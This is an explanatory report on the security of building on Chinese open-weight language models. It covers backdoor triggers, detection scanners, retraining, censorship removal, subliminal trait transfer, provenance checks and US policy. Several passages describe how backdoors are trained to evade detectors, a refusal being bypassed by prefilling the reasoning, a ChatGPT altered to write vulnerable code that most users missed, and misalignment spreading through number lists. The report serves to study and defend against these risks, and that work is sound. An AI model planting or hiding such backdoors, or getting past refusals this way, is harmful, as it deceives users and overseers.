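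This limit applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, built agents with a range of backdoor triggers, including any network address beginning with 172.29. Only one address in 65,536 begins that way. A tester who put a random address in every prompt would need about 196,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, and few testers would think to vary the address. But these addresses are reserved for private networks, so a company that uses them in its offices could set off the backdoor on the first day of use.

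A company should therefore test a model on its own files and messages as well as on public benchmarks. The file path containing "anthropic" that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger would probably never appear in a benchmark, but Anthropic might find it by running the model on its own computers. Such testing doesn't help with a secret phrase that an attacker plans to send by email next year.

### Reconstructing the trigger

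Researchers can search a model for a trigger instead of waiting for one to turn up. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that first gives the model special markers from its chat template. Backdoored models tend to respond with pieces of the data used to poison them, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that stand out in this output and tries each one in a prompt. A real trigger usually draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answer much less random. The scanner doesn't need the exact phrase, because part of a trigger often works too.

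Matsuoka reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1.

The method also assumes that the model has memorised its poisoned data and that the trigger leads to a fixed response. Microsoft acknowledges that backdoors which produce insecure code are harder to reconstruct, because the code differs each time. This is a serious gap, since insecure code is one of the main worries of buyers of Chinese models.

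IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, spent several years on this problem. In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. They also consider the established detection methods computationally infeasible for today's largest language models, because these models accept too many possible inputs.

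### Reading the weights and the activations

Some backdoors leave a trace in the weights that researchers can find without running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it. Ordinary fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first of 49,152 tokens. The method found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

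An attacker who knows the method can defeat it by penalising the telltale score during training. When this was tested, the method failed on all eight models, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The method also needs a trusted original of the model, so it is useful for checking whether a third party has tampered with a copy of Qwen, but not for finding a backdoor that Alibaba put into Qwen from the start.

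Other researchers study activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, on models with a known language-switching trigger. Some features distinguished prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the change of language. Removing the part of a model that recognises a trigger therefore may not stop the behaviour.

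Detectors of this kind may be more useful as alarms during daily operation. Matsuoka cites simple detectors that distinguished imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance, even though their training examples did not include the trigger. A company that self-hosts could run a detector on every prompt and stop the agent when the detector fires. But these results come from models in which researchers had planted the backdoors, and a real attacker might plant something quite different.

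### Comparing a model with a clean relative

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a trusted model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learned to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, which those prompts never set off. The researchers then gave both models 518 groups of new prompts and looked for the groups on which the two models' activations differed most.

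One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not trigger this behaviour, yet they ranked first among the 518 groups, so a reviewer could have guessed what the trigger was about. The method would probably miss a trigger that was a meaningless string of characters, because such a string has no related subjects. The method also gave a much weaker signal for political censorship. With a small DeepSeek model, neither of the two relevant groups reached the top ten.

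Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to escape detection, and concluded that this weakens it. In one version, however, the trigger still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, so a reviewer who read only the top ten groups would miss it. The backdoor also misfired on 8% of similar prompts, which might reveal it. Even so, an attacker who can try several times might accept a 48% success rate.

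None of these methods can prove that a model is clean. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for some networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor that leaves almost no statistical trace in the weights. Even with unlimited computing power, an inspector could do only slightly better than guessing. The proof requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, which ordinary language models don't have. Bogdanov and colleagues note that another construction covers language models but is far from practical.

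A positive result doesn't prove sabotage either. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these in the same way as planted trojans, and a detector may flag both.

### Can further training remove a backdoor?

Companies that build on a Chinese model often train it further, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi, and may hope that this also removes anything harmful. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive standard safety training, and that training against bad behaviour could teach a model to hide its trigger better. Later work has found more effective methods. Matsuoka cites one that disturbs a model's internal activity while training it to behave well. It removed backdoors more successfully, without knowledge of the trigger.

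Huang and colleagues tested a different approach in 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B. They first installed a backdoor, such as one that transferred money when a trigger appeared. Then, acting as a defender who didn't know about it, they installed a second backdoor and trained the model to ignore that one. They hoped this would also remove the original.

Installing a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some other cases, the old trigger survived but set off the new action. Training the model to ignore the new trigger then removed almost all the remaining original backdoors. In one version of this step, the success rate of the original attack fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases.

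This is encouraging where someone added the backdoor by fine-tuning a small model. A backdoor that developers plant during pretraining might be harder to remove, and the experiments didn't test that. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) suggests that how attackers train a backdoor affects whether it survives later training. Attackers can also install several at once. When Huang and colleagues put two to four backdoors in one model, installing a new one erased only about 36% of them.

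The researchers could measure their success because they knew the original triggers. A real defender would not know them, and would see the same normal answers whether or not the backdoor was gone. Even after successful retraining, Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the model's activations. It is unclear whether those traces matter, but Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

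### Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek-R1

Political censorship is easier to work on because anyone can list the likely subjects. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and built a classifier to find users' questions about them, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. It then retrained the model on 40,000 prompts in several languages.

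Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in which people and language models judged the answers. Perplexity reports that the model did as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning.

*R1dacted* (2025) independently tested the retrained model, R1 1776, on 10,030 questions that the original R1 had refused or answered with a stock political response. R1 1776 gave no refusals or stock political responses. By the rule of three, its rate of such responses to questions of this kind is probably below 0.03%.

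The retrained model's answers were not always accurate, though. The researchers also got the original R1 to answer 97.86% of the questions by starting its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking". They then asked GPT-4.1 which model's answer was more factual, and it chose the original R1's 58.17% of the time. OpenAI's o3 favoured the original R1 by an even larger margin. In one case, GPT-4.1 found that R1 1776 had wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

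A second independent check, reported in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), found censorship that Perplexity had missed. Rager, Wendler and colleagues made each model begin a list of subjects it must not discuss, instead of asking it a fixed list of questions. They then tested whether the model really refused those subjects and used them to look for more. On a model whose training data are public, the method found 83% of the topics the model had learned to refuse.

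They applied the method to a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters. At full precision, the model refused none of ten groups of subjects that are sensitive in China. When they stored each weight in 8 bits to save memory, it refused all ten. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision version but had been running the 8-bit version in its live service. Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

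The retraining had evidently suppressed the censorship without fully erasing it, and a small change to the weights brought it back. A company that plans to run a model at 4 or 8 bits should therefore test that version, and test again after any later training. In another experiment, *R1dacted* added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for a small Qwen model. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, but its scores on three mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a buyer could not have detected the censorship from those scores.

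Good results on censorship are even weaker evidence about other trained-in behaviour. Retraining changes a model's response to prompts like those in the new data. If none of Perplexity's 40,000 prompts contained a secret trigger, the retraining did not directly train the model to respond differently when one appears. None of these tests measured whether R1 1776 still writes less secure code for a customer in Tibet.

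### Checking the code instead of the model

A company can avoid some of these problems by checking what the model produces. A backdoor that inserts a security flaw has to put it in the code, so a reviewer can find the flaw without knowing the trigger. Code review also catches accidental flaws, and it works on code from any model.

Code scanners are cheap and fast, but more than a quarter of the programs that Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran checked by hand had flaws that scanners had missed. A second language model can also review the code. CrowdStrike's automated judge was right about 91% of the time. If that rate holds for both vulnerable and secure programs, and 190 of 1,000 programs are vulnerable, the judge would catch 173 of the vulnerable ones, miss 17 and wrongly flag 73 secure ones. This is useful, but the 91% was measured on mostly accidental flaws, and a saboteur could choose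 ones that are harder to see. A reviewer from the same developer as the model that wrote the code might also miss the same flaws, so a company should use one from a different developer.

People often miss flaws in AI-written code when they don't expect sabotage. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 21 people with programming and security experience a version of ChatGPT altered to produce vulnerable code. When the researchers altered it by changing the account's standing instructions, 7 of 8 participants missed the flaws. When they used a malicious browser extension instead, 10 of the other 13 missed them.

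Only 4 of the 21 participants (19%) noticed. With so few participants, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 42%. A professional reviewer looking for flaws would probably do better than someone who just wants working code. But the participants resemble many real users, and Ryu and colleagues deceived them without altering any weights.

Several checks help most when they miss different things. If a model misses 9% of flaws, a person misses 81%, and their mistakes are independent, together they would miss about 7%. Both are likely to miss a subtle flaw, so the real figure would be higher. The checks must also happen before the code runs, which is difficult with an agent that executes its own commands immediately.

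### Can anyone inspect a closed American model?

Defenders of Chinese open-weight models can fairly point out that buyers know even less about closed American ones. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, and so do the methods that read weights or activations. Customers who use Claude or GPT through a company's servers can only test the answers. Their results can go out of date because the developer can change the model at any time, while a downloaded copy stays the same.

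American models have trained-in behaviour too. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the activations of models from different developers without deciding in advance what to look for. They found features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model built on it. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and a mechanism for refusing copyrighted material in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. All these models have open weights, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison on a closed model.

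The usual reply is that customers and courts can hold a domestic developer to account. An American court can order an American company to hand over its training records and can question its engineers under oath. An American customer is unlikely to get either from a company in Hangzhou. Casper and colleagues point out that responsibility for harm is also harder to establish with open-weight models, because several organisations in different countries may have modified a model before it reaches the buyer.

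This is a good argument that a domestic company is unlikely to sabotage a model deliberately, since it would risk its business and its executives' freedom. It is weaker for other threats. The prospect of a lawsuit doesn't stop a stranger from poisoning public web pages, or prevent training from having side effects. Someone also has to notice the harm and trace it to the model, which is hard if the only symptom is slightly worse code.

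With an open-weight model from a domestic developer, the buyer can inspect the model and hold the developer accountable, but still can't see the training data. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) call for models whose data, code and training settings are all public, so that others can rebuild the weights and check the result. They have done this for a small model that ranks search results, but not for a general assistant or coding agent.

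Publishing the data would make many forms of poisoning easier to find, but not all. A reviewer who read every list that Clarke and colleagues used to plant the German answers would have found only numbers.

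## How can a buyer find out who stands behind each layer?

On 19 March 2026, the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for its code editor, and presented it as its own work. According to VentureBeat, a user named Fynn discovered within hours that Composer 2 had started as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Fynn had sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that records what passes between an application and the internet. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317". "Rl" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

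Fynn was lucky, because Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon did the same for Composer 2. Cursor could also have chosen a less revealing name.

Cursor confirmed the discovery. Lee Robinson, one of its vice presidents, said about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, an American host, under "an authorized commercial partnership". VentureBeat questioned whether Cursor had originally credited Kimi as the licence required, but Moonshot did not complain in its statement.

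### What did this mean for customers' code?

Moonshot had no access to customers' code through Composer 2, because Fireworks ran the model. But Composer 2 writes customers' software and was built from Moonshot's weights, so the relevant threat is behaviour trained into those weights.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor trained K2.5 further, first on a large amount of text, mostly code, and then with reinforcement learning on programming tasks in the same harness that customers use. On Cursor's own test, the score rose from 36.0 for K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. On the public test SWE-bench Multilingual, it rose from 65.1 to 73.7 in Cursor's harness, although Moonshot had reported 73.0 for K2.5 in a different setup.

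Cursor's training clearly changed how the model writes code, but we can't infer from its three-quarters share of the computing power how much of Kimi's other behaviour remains. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power to generate attempts, while each update may change the weights only slightly. The changes from one update compressed to a few gigabytes, whereas the model's full weights would take up about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Many small updates add up, but we would need separate tests to find out whether they removed Kimi's political training, or a backdoor if it had one.

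The companies that host Cursor's models do receive customers' code. The April 2026 version of Cursor's *安全* ("Security") page lists its subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' data. It lists Fireworks as hosting Cursor's models in the United States, Canada, Tokyo, the United Arab Emirates and Europe, and Baseten and Together as hosting them in the United States and Canada. A customer who knew only that Fireworks was American might not have expected its code to reach the Emirates. Cursor's entry in Slack's app directory differs from the security page, listing American providers and a few servers in Britain and Japan.

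The harness has the widest access. Even if the customer supplies its own OpenAI key, Cursor's program sends code to Cursor's servers, which build the prompt and forward it to a host. By default, the program also indexes the whole project and checks every ten minutes for changed files to upload. Cursor may send some background tasks to OpenAI or Anthropic regardless of which model the customer has chosen, unless the customer has blocked those companies' models.

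Moonshot got most of the attention, although the code went to Cursor and its hosts. Customers worried about trained-in behaviour had good reason to ask about Kimi, but those worried about leaks needed to look at the hosts and the harness.

These answers soon went out of date. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), so the harness had a new owner. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November but kept its harness. Cursor's *Composer* page says that the newer Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi K2.5, with 85% of the computing power going into Cursor's own training, and that the company is training a larger model from scratch. The page also says that Cursor uses customers' interactions to train Composer and releases an improved version several times a day, so a buyer might be using different weights within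 hours of testing the model.

Cursor "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to the November House report quoted in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

### How does one model descend from another?

Composer 2 is an example of continued training, in which a developer takes existing weights and changes them. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. The new model, or student, never receives the weights of the original, or teacher. Synthetic data is any training text that a model has written, including invented exercises and rewritten web pages. Distillation uses synthetic data, but a developer can also use it without trying to copy the model that wrote it.

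In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. The agencies say the developers extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot allegedly used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

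Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Claude 3.7, also listed, came out a month after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but their dates would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows distillation. It also includes Fable 5, which was generally available for only three days in June before its suspension. Moonshot unveiled K3 in July, so Fable's data could probably have affected only the last stages of K3's training. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but a buyer shouldn't treat the lists as exact records of which models were distilled.

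The agencies also advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. Altered responses could harm other people. If they contain errors, a Chinese developer might train on them and publish the resulting weights, which an American company might then download. A legitimate customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers without knowing why.

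American developers also use Chinese models in training. Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco pretrained its open-weight model Inkling itself. According to Raschka's summary of the company's release, the lab then began fine-tuning with synthetic data from other open-weight models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Most of the later computing power went into reinforcement learning.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) lists "Model dependencies" as "N/A", explaining that Inkling is the first version of its kind. That is reasonable if the question is about weights, since Inkling didn't start from another model's weights. But the EU's form for these summaries covers synthetic data in a separate section, so a buyer who read only the entry on dependencies would wrongly conclude that no other model had shaped Inkling.

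Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes a chain that runs from American models through alleged distillation to Chinese open weights, and from there to Western products. Composer 2 may be an example. If the advisory is right, text from OpenAI's GPT-4o helped train Kimi K2 in Beijing, and Cursor then trained Kimi K2's successor further in America to make Composer 2. Calling Composer 2 just "Chinese" or "American" therefore leaves out most of its history.

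### Which traits pass from teacher to student?

Continued training can preserve anything in the original weights, including a backdoor. A student model trained only on a teacher model's text should pick up what that text shows, such as the teacher's style, mistakes, refusals and political framing. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that some traits also pass through text that seems unrelated to them.

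The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. Harmful traits also passed on through number lists. A model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code wrote lists that made another model misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

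The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student started from different weights. The researchers gave a mathematical reason, which looks like this in simplified form. Let θ be the weights that both models start from. The teacher acquires its trait through a small change εd, where d is the direction of the change and ε its size. Let J be a matrix that describes how the model's outputs change when its weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about εJd. If the student takes one small training step towards those outputs, its weights change by:

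s = αε JᵀJd

Here α is the size of the training step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply s by d:

s · d = αε |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so whatever the text is about, the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves a little towards it. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the result is no longer a square and can be positive or negative. The argument covers only a single small step, but it explains why a shared starting point matters so much.

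Later work suggests the effect is fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have produced different output. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. However, Clarke and colleagues' experiments with German answers showed that adding clean data can strengthen a hidden trait and tie it to a trigger.

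Thinking Machines trained Inkling's starting weights itself, so Inkling is unlikely to have picked up a hidden trait from Kimi's text. It could still have learned Kimi's political framing if its training data included Kimi's answers on political subjects. Buyers should ask which models generated the training data and whether any of them started from the same weights as the product.

### Can documents or tests reveal a model's history?

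A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software, can also list an AI model's base model, datasets and licences. A bill of materials for Composer 2 could have listed Kimi K2.5 as its base model. But the vendor writes the document and can leave out a base model it wants to hide.

Hugging Face has a simpler version, a tag that developers use to name the model they started from. Nguyen and colleagues used these tags to find 419 models that descended from models flagged as unsafe. This works well when developers fill in the tag, but a model without one may still be based on another model.

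A signed hash gives stronger evidence about a file. The developer computes a hash of the weights and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can then tell a genuine copy from a counterfeit. A hash can't show that one model was derived from another, because changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. Cursor could sign a statement that it started from the file with Kimi's hash, but the signature would prove only that Cursor made the statement.

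Comparing two models' weights can reveal whether they share an origin. If their developers started from independent random numbers, the weights in matching parts of the models should be almost uncorrelated. For n pairs of independent weights, the correlation typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. With 10 million pairs, that is about 0.0003, so a correlation of 0.01 would be more than 30 times the typical size. If one model was made by further training the other, the correlation is normally much higher than 0.01.

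A developer can disguise the relationship by reordering parts of the network without changing the model's answers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) includes tests designed to withstand this. Cruder comparisons can lead to disputes. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared how widely the weights were spread in each layer of Huawei's Pangu Pro and an Alibaba model, and reported a correlation of 0.927. The group didn't compare individual weights, and unrelated models might have similar patterns. Huawei said it had developed Pangu independently.

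None of this helps an outsider with Composer 2, because Cursor doesn't publish the weights. Customers can only look for clues in the output. KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* reports that users grew suspicious of Cursor's first Composer model when Chinese text appeared in its code. That was reason for suspicion but not proof of the model's origin, since OpenAI's o1 also sometimes reasoned in Chinese. Asking a model what it is isn't conclusive either. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, perhaps because its training data contained ChatGPT's answers.

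The number of tokens a host bills for can be a better clue, because model families split text in different ways and a descendant usually keeps its parent's method. Developers can also plant a fingerprint, a harmless backdoor that makes the model give a particular answer to a secret phrase. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that these fingerprints can survive fine-tuning. A developer such as Moonshot can use them to recognise its own model inside someone else's product, but a buyer who doesn't know the phrase can't.

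Buyers of closed products mostly have to rely on contracts, and the wording of their questions matters. Cursor says on its security page that none of its infrastructure is in China, that it doesn't directly use any Chinese company as a subprocessor and that, to its knowledge, none of its subprocessors do either. All of that could be true of a product built on a model trained in Beijing. To find out where the weights came from, a buyer has to ask the vendor to name every base model and to give notice before changing one. For identifying hosts, Willison (2025) recommends reading the list of subprocessors, which he compares to looking at a web page's source code.

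### When a gateway chooses the host

A gateway can choose a host for each request by price, speed or availability, and try another if the first one fails. The customer may never learn which company ran the model.

This matters more for agents than for chat. Suppose a gateway picks a host independently for each request and sends 5% of requests to a host the customer would not have approved. If an agent makes 100 requests in a turn, the chance that at least one reaches that host is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. A single request late in the turn can contain every file the agent has read. Some gateways keep a conversation with the same host to save money, which lowers this risk but doesn't reveal the host to the customer.

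OpenRouter lets customers control which hosts receive their requests. A customer can use "only" to list the hosts it accepts and set "allow_fallbacks" to false, so that a request fails if its chosen host is unavailable. Other settings exclude hosts that keep prompts or that run versions of the model with fewer bits per weight. OpenRouter also records which host answered each request, so the customer can check that the settings work. But OpenRouter can still read the prompts, and the customer has to trust its records. An organisation with sensitive data should probably contract directly with one host.

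A product with its own servers can act as a gateway too. Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* says large business customers can pay 10% more for eligible models to keep inference, processing and storage in the United States. If someone chooses an ineligible model, Cursor returns an error instead of sending the request abroad. The guarantee doesn't cover custom models reached through an outside gateway, because that gateway decides where the request goes.

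Gateways can also hide the customer from the host. The distillation advisory describes "transfer stations", grey-market services that Chinese companies allegedly used to reach American models despite regional restrictions. A programmer who buys cheap access to Claude through such a service lets an unknown company read their prompts.

### What should a buyer ask?

A buyer should ask the vendor these questions in writing before signing a contract, and again whenever the product's owner or model changes.

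| Layer | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Which weights did training start from, and who has changed them since? | A bill of materials that names every base model and gives the hashes of open ones, plus a comparison of the weights by an independent tester |
| Weights | Which other models wrote training data? | A list of those models that shows whether any started from the same weights |
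| Weights | How often does the model change? | A fixed version that the customer can select, and a contract that requires notice of updates |
| Host | Which companies run inference, where, and who owns them? | A dated list of subprocessors, company ownership records and a region fixed by contract |
| Host | What happens if the usual host is unavailable? | A test in which the customer blocks that host and the request fails, plus a log of the host for every request |
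| Harness | Who writes the program, and who can change it remotely? | Signed releases, readable source code and a list of features that the vendor can switch on or off |
| Harness | What does it send, and to whom, whichever model is selected? | A recording of its network traffic with every optional feature turned off, and the vendor's explanation of each remaining connection |

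## Do laws and purchasing rules target the layer that carries the risk?

Governments have begun to make some of these choices for buyers, starting with bans on DeepSeek's app. Texas banned it from state-issued devices on 31 January 2025. Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and web services on 4 February, and New York State banned the app from its own devices and networks on 10 February. Officials mainly feared that DeepSeek would collect sensitive data and that the Chinese authorities could obtain it.

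App bans address that fear well, because the app combines a Chinese harness with a Chinese host, and a ban keeps officials from pasting confidential letters into it. But a ban on the app alone leaves open other routes to the same servers, such as an American agent with DeepSeek's address in its settings, so the agency also has to block access to those servers from its network. These bans usually don't affect an American product that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American cloud, and they don't need to for data protection, because DeepSeek never receives what officials paste into that product.

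### The Pentagon's DeepSeek ban

The US defence act for 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order the removal of any AI "developed by" DeepSeek or High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. It also bars contractors from using such AI in their work for the department. Both rules appear in AGORA's database of AI laws, under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

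The word "developed" makes this ban apply to the model's weights. A contractor can't use DeepSeek-R1 on a Pentagon project even on its own machines with no internet connection, though it can use R1 for other customers. The ban is far too broad if the worry is that prompts will reach China. It makes more sense if the worry is insecure code or a backdoor, but then it is hard to see why Congress singled out DeepSeek and only required the secretary to consider removing AI from other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and Moonshot.

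This optional extension applies only to AI developed by certain companies, including any based in China. It would not cover a Chinese cloud company running OpenAI's gpt-oss for a contractor, because an American company developed the model, even though the prompts would go to China. The act also covers "successor" AI but does not specify whether that includes a version retrained by an American company, such as Perplexity's R1 1776.

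Section 1513 of the same act applies regardless of nationality. It requires the department to write security rules for AI and apply them to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host it (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The rules must address insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, so they could cover a careless American host or an American model trained on poisoned web pages. Their strength will depend on the department, which must weigh security against the downsides of slowing AI down. The line "speed wins" appeared in Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo.

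The act also requires the department to assess the AI models it uses, but it allows two years for this, compared with 30 days for banning DeepSeek. Basumallik and colleagues note that the assessment framework is due in June 2027 and the assessments of major systems in January 2028.

### The No Adversarial AI Act

Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters introduced the *No Adversarial AI Act* in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. According to Executive Gov, a news site for government contractors, the bill was a response to reports that DeepSeek and other companies store American users' data in China. That risk depends on who hosts the model, but the bill starts with who developed it. A council of federal purchasing officials would list AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary". Agencies would then have to consider removing AI "provided by" a foreign adversary entity on the list.

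The two phrases can describe different companies. If Amazon runs DeepSeek's model for an agency, a Chinese company developed the AI but an American one provides it, so the duty to consider removal may not apply. If a Chinese cloud company runs an American open-weight model, the roles are reversed, so the AI shouldn't be on the list. The agency's data would still go to China, which is the harm that prompted the bill. Congress could fix this by listing services according to who operates them and who owns the operator.

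The owner of a listed product could have it removed by certifying that no foreign adversary produced or developed it, if the council agreed. The bill doesn't explain how this would work for a product like Composer 2, which an American company built from Chinese weights.

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi tried to attach a similar ban to the defence bill in August 2025 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*, 2025). The DeepSeek section that became law is much narrower. PolicySoup's tracker for the Senate bill, *No Adversarial AI Act*, showed it still in committee in mid-2026 with no votes, and the House version had got no further. Both bills lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

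### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report with 12 recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees want federal agencies and their contractors to stop using models developed in China, apart from a few waivers. The ban would also cover the riskiest uses in critical infrastructure. The committees also want a standard for model provenance, an AI bill of materials, systematic testing of Chinese models and a programme to build American open-weight models.

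The bill of materials suits the problem it addresses. If it had to name base models, Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi from Cursor instead of from an outsider using a proxy. The proposed ban would address the risk of behaviour trained into a model's weights, but it would not cover a Chinese code editor that runs an American model.

The committees' own example of Airbnb shows how much the layers matter. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Alibaba doesn't receive those conversations. The remaining risks are that the model gives slanted or wrong answers, or that someone hijacks the assistant. Airbnb can limit the damage by restricting what the assistant can access.

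Some of the harms in the report fall on people other than the users of Chinese models. In their foreword, the chairmen describe break-ins at several South Korean banks by an attacker who used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese model for a few thousand dollars. A bank can't prevent either by banning Chinese models from its offices.

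### Blacklists and disclosure

The Trump administration has considered several measures short of a ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (July 2026) cites an Axios report that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List in 2025. The list mainly restricts exports to the companies on it, although the article describes it as a way to block American access to their technology. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 under its other name, Zhipu, and Amazon still sells access to its models. As of mid-October, the government had not added any Chinese developers to the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

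A House bill would also penalise distillation. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft that could lead to sanctions on Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models. A committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill would protect American developers from copying but isn't aimed at protecting people who use Chinese models.

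In November, three people told Reuters that the Trump administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Airbnb, for example, would have to post the information on its website. The aim was to discourage use of Chinese models without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support.

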